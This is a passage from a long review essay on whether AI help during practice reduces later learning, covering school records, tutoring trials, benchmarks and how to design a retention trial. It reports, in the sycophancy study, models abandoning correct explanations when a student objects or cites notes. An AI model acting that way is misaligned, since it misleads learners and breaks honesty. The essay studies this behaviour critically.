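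This argument doesn't work for the earliest users. The researchers estimate a loss of about 25 per cent in early 2023 among pupils who said they had started using AI five months before, in September or October 2022. ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November 2022, and China blocked it. Doubao followed in August 2023. Older language models existed, but it is hard to believe that secondary school pupils in this county used them for homework. If these pupils started later than they said, chatbots can't explain why their scores had already fallen by early 2023.

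This problem particularly affects the entrance exam result. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed. Each pupil also took the relevant entrance exam only once after starting to use AI, so the apparent growth of the loss over two years comes from comparing different pupils who reported different start dates. The finding that the loss in monthly exams shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent by June 2025 also depends on these early users. The main six-month estimate should depend less on them, because few pupils reported using AI before 2024.

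Selection into AI use seems a smaller problem, at least in what the researchers could measure. Users and non-users had similar backgrounds and almost the same exam scores beforehand. But some pupils may have started using AI because they had just lost interest in school, which earlier scores wouldn't show. Fading interest could also explain the larger losses among heavy users, since a pupil who stops caring about homework may use AI more and also learn less in class.

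The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. The direction is the same in the monthly exams, the county-wide exams and the Turkish experiment, but a loss of 1.4 SD needs to be confirmed using dates of first use recorded by software rather than recalled from memory.

### Does spending less time cause the loss?

Pupils who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their homework scores were higher than the non-users', so they probably were using AI for homework. Their exam scores before they started using AI were close to average, so they don't seem to have been unusually able.

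Some readers took this as good news. According to the essay *The 50 Percent Problem*, the Google researcher Blake Richards argued that pupils who use AI do as well as others, or better, once study time is taken into account. The essay's objection is that adjusting for study time removes the main thing AI changed. The objection is right, because how pupils use AI partly determines how long they spend on homework. Pupils who used AI but still worked for an hour may have had stricter parents or a stronger wish to learn, and they might have done equally well or better without AI.

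Such pupils were also a minority. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished their homework in less than 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users. David Strömberg told the essay's author that only four pupils in this group ever spent more than 65 minutes.

Lost study time alone is unlikely to explain the lower exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that AI saved pupils between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, only 5 or 6 per cent of their total study time, including lessons. For this to cause a 20 per cent loss, an hour of homework would have to be worth several hours of other study. This may be partly true, since homework gives pupils practice in producing answers and may help them follow the next lesson.

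Among AI users, short homework times seem to be mainly a sign that pupils had AI do the work. Exam scores were about equally low whether pupils took 20 minutes or 45. If time spent mattered most, the pupils who took 45 minutes should have done better. Between 45 and 50 minutes, exam scores rose quickly while homework scores fell, as we would expect if these pupils were doing more of the work themselves and making more mistakes.

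### What does heavy use show?

Chen and colleagues' study of proof learning has both random assignment and records of voluntary use, so it shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In the randomised comparison, early access raised homework scores by 2.6 points but did not significantly change scores on the next exam (confidence interval from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7).

Later, when everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the following exam. Students who were less confident at the start sent more messages, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence and an earlier exam score. Students who were struggling at that point could still have both asked for more help and done worse, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores.

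Students could also get AI feedback on a proof, but only after submitting their own attempt. Greater use of this tool was not associated with lower exam scores. This is compatible with the idea that trying first helps. However, students chose which tool to use, and Chen and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a difference between the two tools' effects.

Quick, accurate practice can also be a sign of skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for practice records that resembled AI use, with more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick corrections.

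Among users not known to have reached the finals of either of two major contests that ban AI, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved less. Each standard deviation increase in this measure went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. There was no clear link among finalists. Among university finalists who had started competitive programming since mid-2021, when the first popular AI coding assistant appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to be on teams that solved slightly more problems (p = 0.055).

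Yao attributes this to qualifying rounds without AI, which exclude people who let AI replace their practice and leave those who use it to practise better. This explanation is plausible but tentative. The last result covers only 67 people, and the difference between finalists and other users depends on who stayed active on the site. The measure may also track AI use poorly, since the shift towards first-attempt solutions was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to help. The study is still a useful warning about the other records in this section, because a short homework time or a correct first answer can come from either a skilled student or a chatbot, and an unaided test is needed to distinguish the two.

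### Which predictions can school records test?

School records can test prediction 1, that supplied answers raise scores during practice and lower them on a later unaided test. The Chinese records show both changes in the same pupils. The ALEKS records show faster practice and lower supervised scores in different groups of students. Both results support the prediction, but neither study shows how often students took complete answers.

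Prediction 4, that easy practice does worse relative to harder practice as the delay before the test grows, is about forgetting the same material over time. The growing loss on the Chinese entrance exams doesn't confirm it, because pupils who had used AI for longer had also done more of their coursework with it. They could have lost more marks without forgetting anything faster. Testing the prediction would require an early and a late test on the same topic.

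The records are only a rough test of prediction 5, that novices facing complex material lose least from full explanations. The top third of Chinese pupils lost more on monthly exams than the bottom third (24 against 16 per cent), which may fit the prediction, but younger pupils lost more than older ones (24 against 17 per cent). A low-scoring pupil also isn't necessarily a novice on a given topic, and the researchers didn't record whether pupils asked for explanations or just answers.

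That gap makes it impossible to test prediction 2, that the loss falls on people who take answers and not on those who ask for explanations. Chat logs could show what students asked for and whether they had tried the problem first. This would also help with prediction 3, but a proper test of either prediction still needs random assignment.

Testing Prediction 6, that learners rate the easier condition as better for learning, would require a survey, because neither set of records includes how much students thought they had learned. The Chinese pupils could easily have been misled by their homework marks, because among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores tended to do worst in exams.

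## How does a model's help differ from a human tutor's?

The biggest difference is that a learner using a model controls the difficulty. A classroom teacher decides how hard the work is and when to help, whereas someone using a chatbot can get the answer at any moment, with almost no effort and no embarrassment. Models also differ from human tutors in when they offer help, what information they have about the learner, whether they keep any record of past sessions, what their training rewarded and what happens when they are wrong. Developers can change most of this, and in some trials learners did about as well with a model's help as with a person's.

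### Who controls the amount of help?

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a chess trial that shows the effect of learner control most clearly. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had more than 200 chess club students train for three months with an AI tutor that gave tips at important moments. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button for extra help, which could show them the best next move.

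Students who could press a button for AI help improved by 30 per cent, while those without it improved by 64 per cent, and the gap remained weeks after training ended. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, students pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last, even though they knew they were relying on it too much. Skilled players also overused it, though the most motivated students lost less.

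The loss was linked to requests for help with problems that were hard but within the student's reach. Help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference, as the Bjorks' theory would suggest. Students with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games, so less practice may explain some of the gap. Everyone had AI tips, so the trial can't show whether students with the button learned less than they would have without AI.

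The rise in requests suggests that learners may ask for far more help once they are used to having it. Most of the experiments in earlier sections lasted a single session, so they may have missed this effect. Coaching might slow the increase. One student in Jin and colleagues' experiment said that HelpCoach helped with "fighting our urges" to take the easy route.

But learner control doesn't always do harm. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test that paid for correct answers. Some students had an AI tutor throughout, some got it after ten minutes of reading, and some never had it. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those without it. They also scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait, though this difference could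 be due to chance (p = 0.066). Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the delay would help.

The two trials differ in what the help could replace. The chess button chose the student's move, and choosing moves was the skill being practised. The Berlin students were reading, so the tutor could explain the text but had no exercises to solve for them. They also couldn't finish early, and they took the test immediately. The result counts slightly against prediction 3, about trying before getting help, but ten minutes of reading isn't an attempt at a problem.

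Students misused the hint buttons in older tutoring software too, but a chatbot can answer questions from almost any course, so a teacher can't remove access to its help by choosing different software. Learners may also feel less judged by a chatbot than by a person, which would make it easier to ask for an answer, but also help a shy pupil ask a question they would never put to a teacher.

### When does help arrive?

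A human tutor can notice that a pupil is stuck and step in, while most AI tutors wait for a question. *Turning Errors into Successes* points out that learners can then ask for help before trying, or make a mistake and never ask. Students using educational software often abandon an assignment after a mistake, so a tutor that waits may get no chance to help.

Teo and colleagues' benchmark, INT-BENCH (July 2026), tests how well models choose when to interrupt. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the student and wrote out its reasoning as it worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A second model, the teacher, had the correct solution and received this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send a message, but it could send only one. The student then continued from that point with the message in view.

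The four teacher models interrupted in 90 per cent of cases, after seeing an average of 18 per cent of the student's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 interrupted 98 per cent of the attempts in which the student had reached the right answer alone. In mathematics, Google's Gemini 3 Flash interrupted 13 per cent of such attempts.

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Half watched the reasoning unfold, and the other half read the whole attempt before deciding whether and where they would have stepped in. The models did the task both ways.

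| | People, watching | Models, watching | People, whole attempt | Models, whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Average point in the reasoning | 74% | 24% | 63% | 57% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| Messages giving the full solution | 5% | 14% | 7% | 10% |
| Messages nearly giving the solution | 30% | 45% | 14% | 51% |

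In one puzzle, a column of words changed gradually from BEETROOT to YOURSELF, and the answer was "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 explained that "beetroot" sounds like "be true to" after seeing only the student's opening words. A person who had read all the reasoning told the student to say the phrase aloud.

Teo and colleagues conclude that models tend to give complete solutions, but their count supports a weaker claim. About one message in seven gave a complete solution, and well over half either gave one or came close.

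The models timed their help poorly partly because they had no information about how the attempt would end. When they were given the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they left successful students alone. People still stepped in with these students, sometimes to praise them or point out a flaw in their reasoning. A simple remedy is to let learners finish and then respond to their mistakes, as the NUMI tutor in Tennessee mostly did.

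Instructions alone may not make a model hold back. In a check on the code problems, GPT-5.2 interrupted just as often and as early when told to interrupt only if truly necessary. When it received the student's reasoning in pieces of 300 characters, it interrupted after the first piece. Its timing seems to have depended on when it could first interrupt rather than on what the student had written.

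The interruptions changed 25.5 per cent of the interrupted attempts from wrong to right and 5.4 per cent from right to wrong. They didn't reliably help the student with new problems that needed the same skill. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the student was a model that had the earlier problem in its prompt and couldn't become bored or frustrated. INT-BENCH compares models with 50 adults who weren't trained teachers, and more than half of them had no teaching experience. It also tests a situation that chatbot users seldom meet, because most chatbots can't interrupt.

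### Can a model tutor as well as a person?

A model did at least as well as experienced tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), although tutors checked each of the model's messages before sending it. Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform, ran this trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 received a written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Researchers randomly assigned the tutor in each chat either to write the messages or to supervise LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

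The tutors approved 76 per cent of LearnLM's messages either unchanged or with only a character or two changed, often to remove an emoji. The table shows the share of pupils who answered correctly after getting help.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Any further attempt on the topic | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| First question on the next topic | 56% | 61% | 66% |

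LearnLM's lead on the next topic could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind the human tutors to 12.4 points ahead. The LearnLM team describes the pupils' understanding as more durable, but the trial had no delayed test.

Pacing was the most common reason for the tutors' edits, at 44 per cent. LearnLM would keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on, and some pupils lost interest. This is the opposite of the weakness in INT-BENCH, so giving too much help isn't a fixed trait of language models. But the tutors corrected the pacing before it reached the pupils, so the trial doesn't show how LearnLM would have done alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found AI tutoring equivalent to expert human tutoring for gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

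Single replies from models also get good ratings. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies by expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models to pupils' mistakes. Human raters had judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the pupil what to do next. On average, the larger models came close to the experts, and the novices did much worse.

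The models were less likely than the experts to press pupils to check an answer or explain their reasoning. This matters for retention because a pupil who has to explain a step gets some practice at producing it. The ratings may not reflect this difference, since none of the four criteria directly penalises giving away the answer. The models' replies were also longer, more polite and harder to read. The models date from about 2024, and newer ones may press pupils more.

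### What does the helper know about the learner?

Older tutoring programs follow rules about what each step of a problem requires. Lynnette, a program for practising equations, links every step to particular skills, such as dividing both sides by a constant. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) tested whether language models adapt to a pupil's work when they receive this kind of information.

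The researchers took 75 moments from sessions in which parents helped their children use the program Lynnette, and asked three models to suggest what the parent might say. They then repeated each request five times, leaving out one kind of information each time, such as the child's errors or the program's hints. If a model was using the child's errors, its suggestions should have changed when the errors were missing.

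Borchers and Shou found a significant change in the models' replies in only one of 15 comparisons, when they removed the errors from the prompt for Meta's Llama3-70B (p = 0.035). Chance alone would produce at least one such result in 15 about half the time. But the test could also have missed real changes, because it counted a change only if two replies to the same moment differed more than replies paired at random, most of which were about different moments. The study is therefore weak evidence that these models failed to adapt, and no evidence about the models of late 2026.

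A model can adapt its help only to the information it receives. Eedi gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. A chatbot usually gets far less from a pupil who pastes in a homework question or, like many in the Khanmigo trial, types only a word or two. Eedi's human tutors also worked by text chat, so unlike a tutor in the room, they couldn't see a pupil hesitate or look confused.

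LearnLM also had no record of past sessions. One tutor regretted that it couldn't greet a pupil it had already helped twice. The more serious problem for retention is that a helper without such a record can't space out practice, return to a topic the pupil has begun to forget, or give less help the second time. Developers can give a model these records, but the Eedi trial didn't test whether doing so would help pupils remember more.

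### What does the model's training reward?

Teachers usually find out how their pupils do in the exam, whereas developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences between individual replies. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) argues that this training penalises withholding information, because the benefit of doing so appears only later in the conversation.

Learners' ratings could make the problem worse. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials in an online Python course at the University of Michigan, where students could request AI hints. In the first trial, the system asked some students to reflect on their work before seeing the hint, some afterwards and some not at all. Those who had to reflect first wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints. In the second, more specific reflection questions also led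 to better reflections and lower satisfaction.

A developer who trained a model on those ratings would teach it to skip the reflection. The trials don't show that skipping it would harm learning, because immediate performance was about the same in every group. Students could also resubmit their assignments, and almost all got full marks on most of them, which left little room for the groups' marks to differ.

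Training on preferences can also make a model agree with a learner who is wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with scripted conversations in which a student defends a misconception. GPT-5.2 gave way more often when the student cited class notes or asked not to be told they were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave way when the student used advanced terms that didn't apply. When a model gives way, the learner misses the correction that makes difficult practice useful. Human tutors soften corrections too, and the study compared two models but no human tutors.

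### What happens when the model is wrong?

Beginners often fail to notice a chatbot's mistakes. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Tiffany Li and colleagues, in which 177 people studied introductory statistics with a chatbot whose replies contained planted errors. They had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error, even though they could check replies with a textbook and a search engine and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. They got 25 to 30 per cent of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for people whose chatbot made no errors. The errors did more harm to people who knew less about statistics.

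In another experiment, reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners either no feedback on mathematics problems or feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who received none. They also spent longer on the task, and Steinbach and colleagues suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Feedback that was wrong half the time brought no clear benefit, possibly because learners found it harder to know when to trust it.

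Neither experiment shows what people remembered later. GPT Base's frequent errors didn't seem to explain the lower exam scores in the Turkish classrooms, so an error during practice doesn't necessarily become a lasting misconception. Errors are probably a smaller problem for school mathematics now than they were then. In the Eedi trial, the tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 messages, although it had been given an explanation of each pupil's mistake. But as errors become rarer, learners have less reason to check for them.

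### Which predictions carry over?

Predictions 4 and 6 should apply equally to help from a model and from a human tutor, because they concern the learner's memory and judgement. If easy practice leads to faster forgetting, or makes people overestimate what they have learned, it shouldn't matter whether a model or a person made the practice easy.

Prediction 1, about supplied answers, also applies unchanged to a learner who takes answers instead of working them out. But to predict what will happen when a school gives its pupils a chatbot, we must also assume how often they will ask for answers. The chess trial suggests that their behaviour in the first week is a poor predictor of their behaviour in the twelfth.

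Learner choice matters even more for predictions 2 and 3. A student who asks for an explanation can ask for just the answer in the next message, and one who means to try first can give up after thirty seconds. An experimenter can prevent this, but a teacher who sets homework usually can't. Prediction 5, about novices who get full explanations, depends instead on the explanations being accurate, since novices are the least able to tell when one is wrong.

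Kapur's full design relies on a teacher discussing several failed solutions from the class. Ordinary chatbot use has no clear counterpart to this, because someone working alone brings at most one attempt, and the chatbot's reply may ignore it. Prediction 3 keeps only the order of events from Kapur's design, so if the prediction failed with an ordinary chatbot, productive failure could still work in classrooms as Kapur describes.

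Some learners ask a chatbot for more help each week even though they know it holds them back, and chatbots sometimes abandon a correct explanation because the learner objects. Neither desirable difficulties nor productive failure predicts these behaviors. Explaining the first requires a theory of habit and self-control, and the second depends on how developers train the model.

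## How can a trial with people test what a model's help does to retention?

To learn what a particular model's help does to retention, researchers have to randomly assign who gets it, take it away, and test everyone again weeks later. Few have done this. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, and much of it came from short experiments, such as a single 20-minute session. An update under the same title (Stanford SCALE, 2026) reported that the count had risen to 52 papers by November.

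### The groups and the tests

Suppose the learners are pupils aged 14 and 15, and the material is the kind of algebra that Maya found hard. The pupils take a pretest, have a short lesson, practise for 40 minutes and come back four weeks later. A computer assigns each of them at random to one of four kinds of practice:

- a textbook and notes, without AI
- an answer-giving assistant
- the same model, with instructions to withhold the solution
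- the answer-giving assistant again, locked until the pupil submits an attempt

All three AI groups use the same model, so they differ only in the rule about revealing solutions. In each of these groups, the model also gets the correct solutions, unlike in the Turkish classrooms, where only GPT Tutor had them. Pupils in all four groups see the correct answer after submitting each problem, because prediction 1 compares AI help with practice that includes corrections.

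The lock is the hardest part to get right, since a pupil can type anything to open it. Researchers could require a line of working and at least three minutes on the problem before it opens, and count that time towards the 40 minutes.

| Measure | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | Before the lesson | Identifying novices and making later comparisons more precise |
| Practice score | During practice | Performance, with whatever help is available |
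| Minutes worked and chat records | During practice | Checking study time and what pupils asked for |
| Pupil's own estimate | After practice, before any test | The score the pupil expects in four weeks |
| Immediate unaided test | Same session, half the pupils | What pupils can do when practice ends |
| Delayed test | Four weeks later, all pupils | Retention |
| Transfer questions | Part of both tests | Use of the method on a new kind of problem |

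Only a random half of each group should take the immediate test, because taking a test is also retrieval practice and can slow forgetting, as it may have done in Bergh and Vassar's experiment.

Testing all six predictions also requires splitting the pupils with the answer-giving assistant in half. When they ask for help, one half gets only the final answer and the other gets the full solution with reasons. Pupils who have to try first also get the full solution.

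| Prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 1. Supplied answers lower later scores | Answer-giving assistant against no AI, on the delayed test |
| 2. The loss falls on people who take answers | Bare answers against full solutions, on the delayed test |
| 3. Trying first is better | Full solutions after an attempt against full solutions at once, on transfer and routine questions |
| 4. Easy practice compares worse after a delay | The gap between no AI and the answer-giving assistant, on the immediate and delayed tests |
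| 5. Novices lose least from explanations | Full solutions against no AI, for low and high pretest scores and for simple and complex problems |
| 6. Learners rate the easier condition higher | Expected scores in each group, alongside actual ones |

Schools will want to know how the withholding tutor did compared with both the answer-giving assistant and no AI, even though none of the predictions is about that tutor.

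### How many pupils?

A trial that is too small will usually miss a real loss. The standard formula for comparing two groups is:

pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, known as its power, if the true difference is d. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pupils.

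| Difference to detect | Pupils per group | Pupils per group if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 90 |
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 249 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 561 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 2,243 |

It is sensible to design a trial to detect a difference of 0.2 SD, since the two largest experiments on answer-giving assistants found losses of about that size. Shen and Tamkin had 26 programmers in each group, which is only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.78 SD or more.

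Adjusting for pretest scores reduces the number of pupils needed. If pretest scores correlate at 0.7 with delayed scores, the number roughly halves, from 392 per group to 200 (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils increases the number. With 25 pupils in a class and a tenth of the variation in scores between classes, each group needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times the original 392, or about 1,330. Some researchers will still assign whole classes, because pupils who sit together can show each other what the chatbot wrote.

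Prediction 4 needs the largest sample because it compares two gaps. The immediate gap comes from the half of the pupils who took the early test, and the delayed gap should come from the other half, because the early test is itself extra practice. Using half the pupils doubles the variance of each gap, and subtracting one gap from the other doubles it again. Detecting a widening of 0.2 SD therefore takes four times 392, or about 1,570 pupils per group. The need for such a large sample may help explain why the evidence on this prediction is so limited.

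### Two models with the same practice scores

Suppose researchers run the trial with two answer-giving assistants, X and Y. X writes out every solution in full, while Y leaves the last step to the pupil. The scores below are invented. They are out of 100 and have a standard deviation of 20.

| | No AI | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Practice score | 50 | 80 | 80 |
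| Expected score in four weeks | 50 | 62 | 60 |
| Immediate unaided test | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Delayed test | 50 | 45 | 51 |
| Transfer questions on the delayed test | 34 | 29 | 36 |

A developer would judge models X and Y equal from practice scores or from a test given right after practice. Four weeks later, however, pupils who used X score 6 points (0.3 SD) lower than those who used Y and 5 points lower than those who had no AI. Pupils' own estimates wouldn't have revealed this, because they expected slightly more from X. A trial with about 174 pupils per model could detect the difference between X and Y, but only on the delayed test.

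### What could make the result misleading?

Pupils who return for the delayed test may differ from those who don't, and the two groups may lose different kinds of pupils. Unequal exclusions made Liu and colleagues' first fractions result unreliable. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case. The trial tested Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science (the exams pupils in England take at about 16), and Medly paid for it. For four weeks, pupils revised for about half an hour a week, either with Medly or with any other resources they chose. The Medly group then averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). But 27.7 per cent of the Medly group had dropped out by then, compared with 33.2 per cent of the others.

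Unequal dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the Medly group had dropped out at the other group's rate, about 8 per cent of the pupils who finished with Medly would have left. In the worst case, these were all top scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, removing them would cut Medly's advantage to a little under 0.2 SD. Researchers running a longer trial should publish the same calculation, and they can keep dropout down by giving the delayed test in an ordinary lesson.

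Pupils may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. Using it on a test can hide the loss that the trial is meant to detect, especially when one group cheats more, as the AI group did at Middlebury. A supervised test on paper prevents most of this cheating. Secret use during practice is also a risk, as in Barcaui's trial.

The four weeks before the delayed test are harder to control, because pupils in every group will go on using chatbots for homework. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, acknowledges in its invitation to research teams, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), that nobody can control this perfectly, and asks for practical ways to follow pupils up anyway. One way is to choose a topic the class won't revisit during those weeks, which also avoids the revision that may have closed the gap in Nigeria.

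Pupils who get answers from the model will finish a fixed set of problems early or get through more problems in a fixed 40 minutes, so researchers can't hold both study time and the number of problems constant. Fixing the time tests the theories better, since they are about what a given amount of study achieves. A school deciding what to allow for homework would learn more from a trial in which pupils stop when they like.

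The model may change before the trial ends. Harrison and colleagues call this intervention drift and point out that a sound result may describe a product that schools can no longer get. Researchers should use one exact version throughout, keep its instructions and save every conversation. A model with downloadable weights is safer, since the developer can't alter or withdraw the researchers' copy. Researchers should also run all the groups over the same weeks, so that any change affects the AI groups equally.

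Finally, a test can be too close to the practice. The Education Endowment Foundation says that most studies measure learning straight after a short period of use, or with a test that closely matches the purpose of the product. In the Medly trial, the test had five questions on the topic pupils had just revised. An AI marked the answers and class teachers checked the marks, so the marking wasn't independent. For its second trial, Eedi chose STAR Maths, another company's assessment, according to Eedi's *Launched*. The trial involves 1,525 pupils in four groups at ten UK schools and lasts 12 weeks. A general test like this is fairer, but it covers a lot that pupils never practised, so a real effect will look smaller on it. It is probably best for outsiders to write both routine and transfer questions on the topic, without seeing the practice problems.

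### StudentBench

The nearest existing test is *StudentBench*, published in September 2026 by Handshake AI, part of a careers platform for students. It compared AI tutors with human tutors on questions like those in the GRE. The analysis covers 2,383 adults with a median age of 21, who earned $50 per session regardless of their scores. Most took either the Quantitative or the Verbal section, and 86 took both.

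People began each session with a 27-question test and then spent about five minutes going over their mistakes. Next they had an hour of tutoring or of something else, followed by a second 27-question test. Former GRE question writers and experienced tutors had matched the two tests question by question, and about half the people took them in the opposite order, so that a harder second test wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of learning.

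The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. In each section, most people worked with one of 13 AI tutors by text chat. Others had an experienced human tutor on a video call, and a control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Both the human and AI tutors had information on what the student got wrong on the first test, but no access to the second. The AI tutors worked from fairly simple instructions to plan the lesson, write practice problems and teach.

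The table shows how many percentage points more people gained with tutoring than with the videos.

| | AI tutors | Human tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Verbal | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Both sections | 6.2 | 7.0 |

A gain of 6.2 points is equivalent to between one and two more correct answers out of 27. People who watched the videos also improved, by about 7.8 points, presumably because they had just taken a similar test and reviewed their mistakes. Without this group for comparison, all of that improvement would have seemed to come from the tutors.

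### What does equivalent mean?

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two treatments work about equally well. Finding no significant difference between them isn't enough. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore in either direction. They then test whether the true difference is above the margin's lower limit and, separately, whether it is below the upper limit. The treatments count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which happens when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

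*StudentBench* set its equivalence margin at a quarter of the standard deviation of people's gains, or 4.09 points in either direction. After adjustment for first-test scores and test order, people with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than people with human tutors. The interval for this difference, from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more, falls inside the margin, so AI and human tutoring count as equivalent across both sections (p = 0.015).

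The margin is generous, however. Human tutoring added only 7.0 points to the video group's gain, so a tutor who added less than half of that could still pass. The interval is more informative, since it implies that the AI tutors were at worst about a third less effective than the human ones. The margin is also about as large as the loss in the Turkish classrooms, so a trial meant to detect harm should use a narrower one.

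The trial also didn't show equivalence in the Verbal section, where people with AI tutors gained 2.19 points less than those with human tutors, and the interval (from 4.31 less to 0.07 less) went outside the margin. The human-tutor data are limited to 140 sessions with nine tutors per section, and results from students who shared a tutor aren't fully independent. The overall result held after excluding people who had taken both sections, but neither section showed equivalence in a simpler check that didn't adjust for first-test scores.

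Several of the threats described above also apply here. The researchers left out 186 AI sessions in which people had barely used the tutor, but applied no similar rule to the people who watched videos. Putting 184 of those sessions back hardly changed the comparison with human tutors (the AI tutors were 0.43 points behind instead of 0.58). The test page recorded when people switched to another browser tab, but this couldn't rule out help from a phone. The researchers dropped Anthropic's Sonnet model from the combined ranking because it changed from version 4.6 to version 5 between the two sections.

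That ranking covers 12 AI tutors, with average gains from 12.1 to 16.0 points and no significant differences between them (p = 0.755). The choice of model could still matter, because each tutor had only 153 to 179 sessions, enough to reliably detect only a difference of around 5 points or more between two tutors. Models X and Y would have tied in this ranking regardless of how much their students remembered a month later.

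### Why does this leave retention open?

People in *StudentBench* took the second test right after the hour of tutoring, so the results measure what they could do at the end of a session. Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders were also ahead right after studying. We can't tell from these scores whether the AI tutors taught people something lasting or a method that most of them would forget within a month.

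The other obstacle is that the control group watched videos and answered no practice problems, while people with AI tutors answered about 21 each. An hour with a book of GRE problems and an answer key might also have added 6 points, in which case the tutoring itself would have added nothing. In the Quantitative section, people gained about 5.6 points more for every ten extra problems they got right on the first try, which hints that practice mattered. But people who are quick or keen will both solve more problems and improve more.

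Another reason Prediction 1 remains untested is that *StudentBench* has no answer-giving assistant to compare its tutors with. The tutors were told to teach the method rather than hand over answers, and the software invited people to try problems first, so the setup is closest to that of the withholding group in the trial above.

*StudentBench* acknowledges that it lacks both a delayed test and a group practising alone. It argues that long studies are slow and that models improve so fast that the results would be out of date. Adding both would still be fairly simple. The researchers could give some people an hour of GRE problems with an answer key, and invite all participants back for a test a month later. To detect a difference of 0.2 SD, the group practising alone would need about twice as many people as the 190 sessions with videos.

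### Keeping pace with new models

Speed is a serious concern. *StudentBench* tested neither OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though both were already out when it appeared. A trial with a four-week delay takes at least four weeks, and recruiting several thousand pupils takes much longer.

Harrison and colleagues propose that teachers repeatedly run small randomised trials in their own classes, using a web platform that assigns pupils to groups and analyses the scores. The Medly trial worked this way, with 39 teachers' trials averaging about 24 pupils each at the start. On its own, a trial in a class of 30, with 15 pupils in each group, can reliably detect only a difference of about 1 SD. Combining 26 such classes gives 390 pupils per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 SD.

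Schools could start a new round every month with whatever model was current. After the wait for the first round's delayed test, new results would arrive monthly. Averaging results across rounds assumes that successive versions are similar enough. Harrison and colleagues think they often will be, because features such as feedback on errors change more slowly than the underlying model, but they want every version recorded so that researchers can check. The Medly trial had no long follow-up, so nobody has yet shown that teachers can get pupils to return for delayed tests in repeated rounds.

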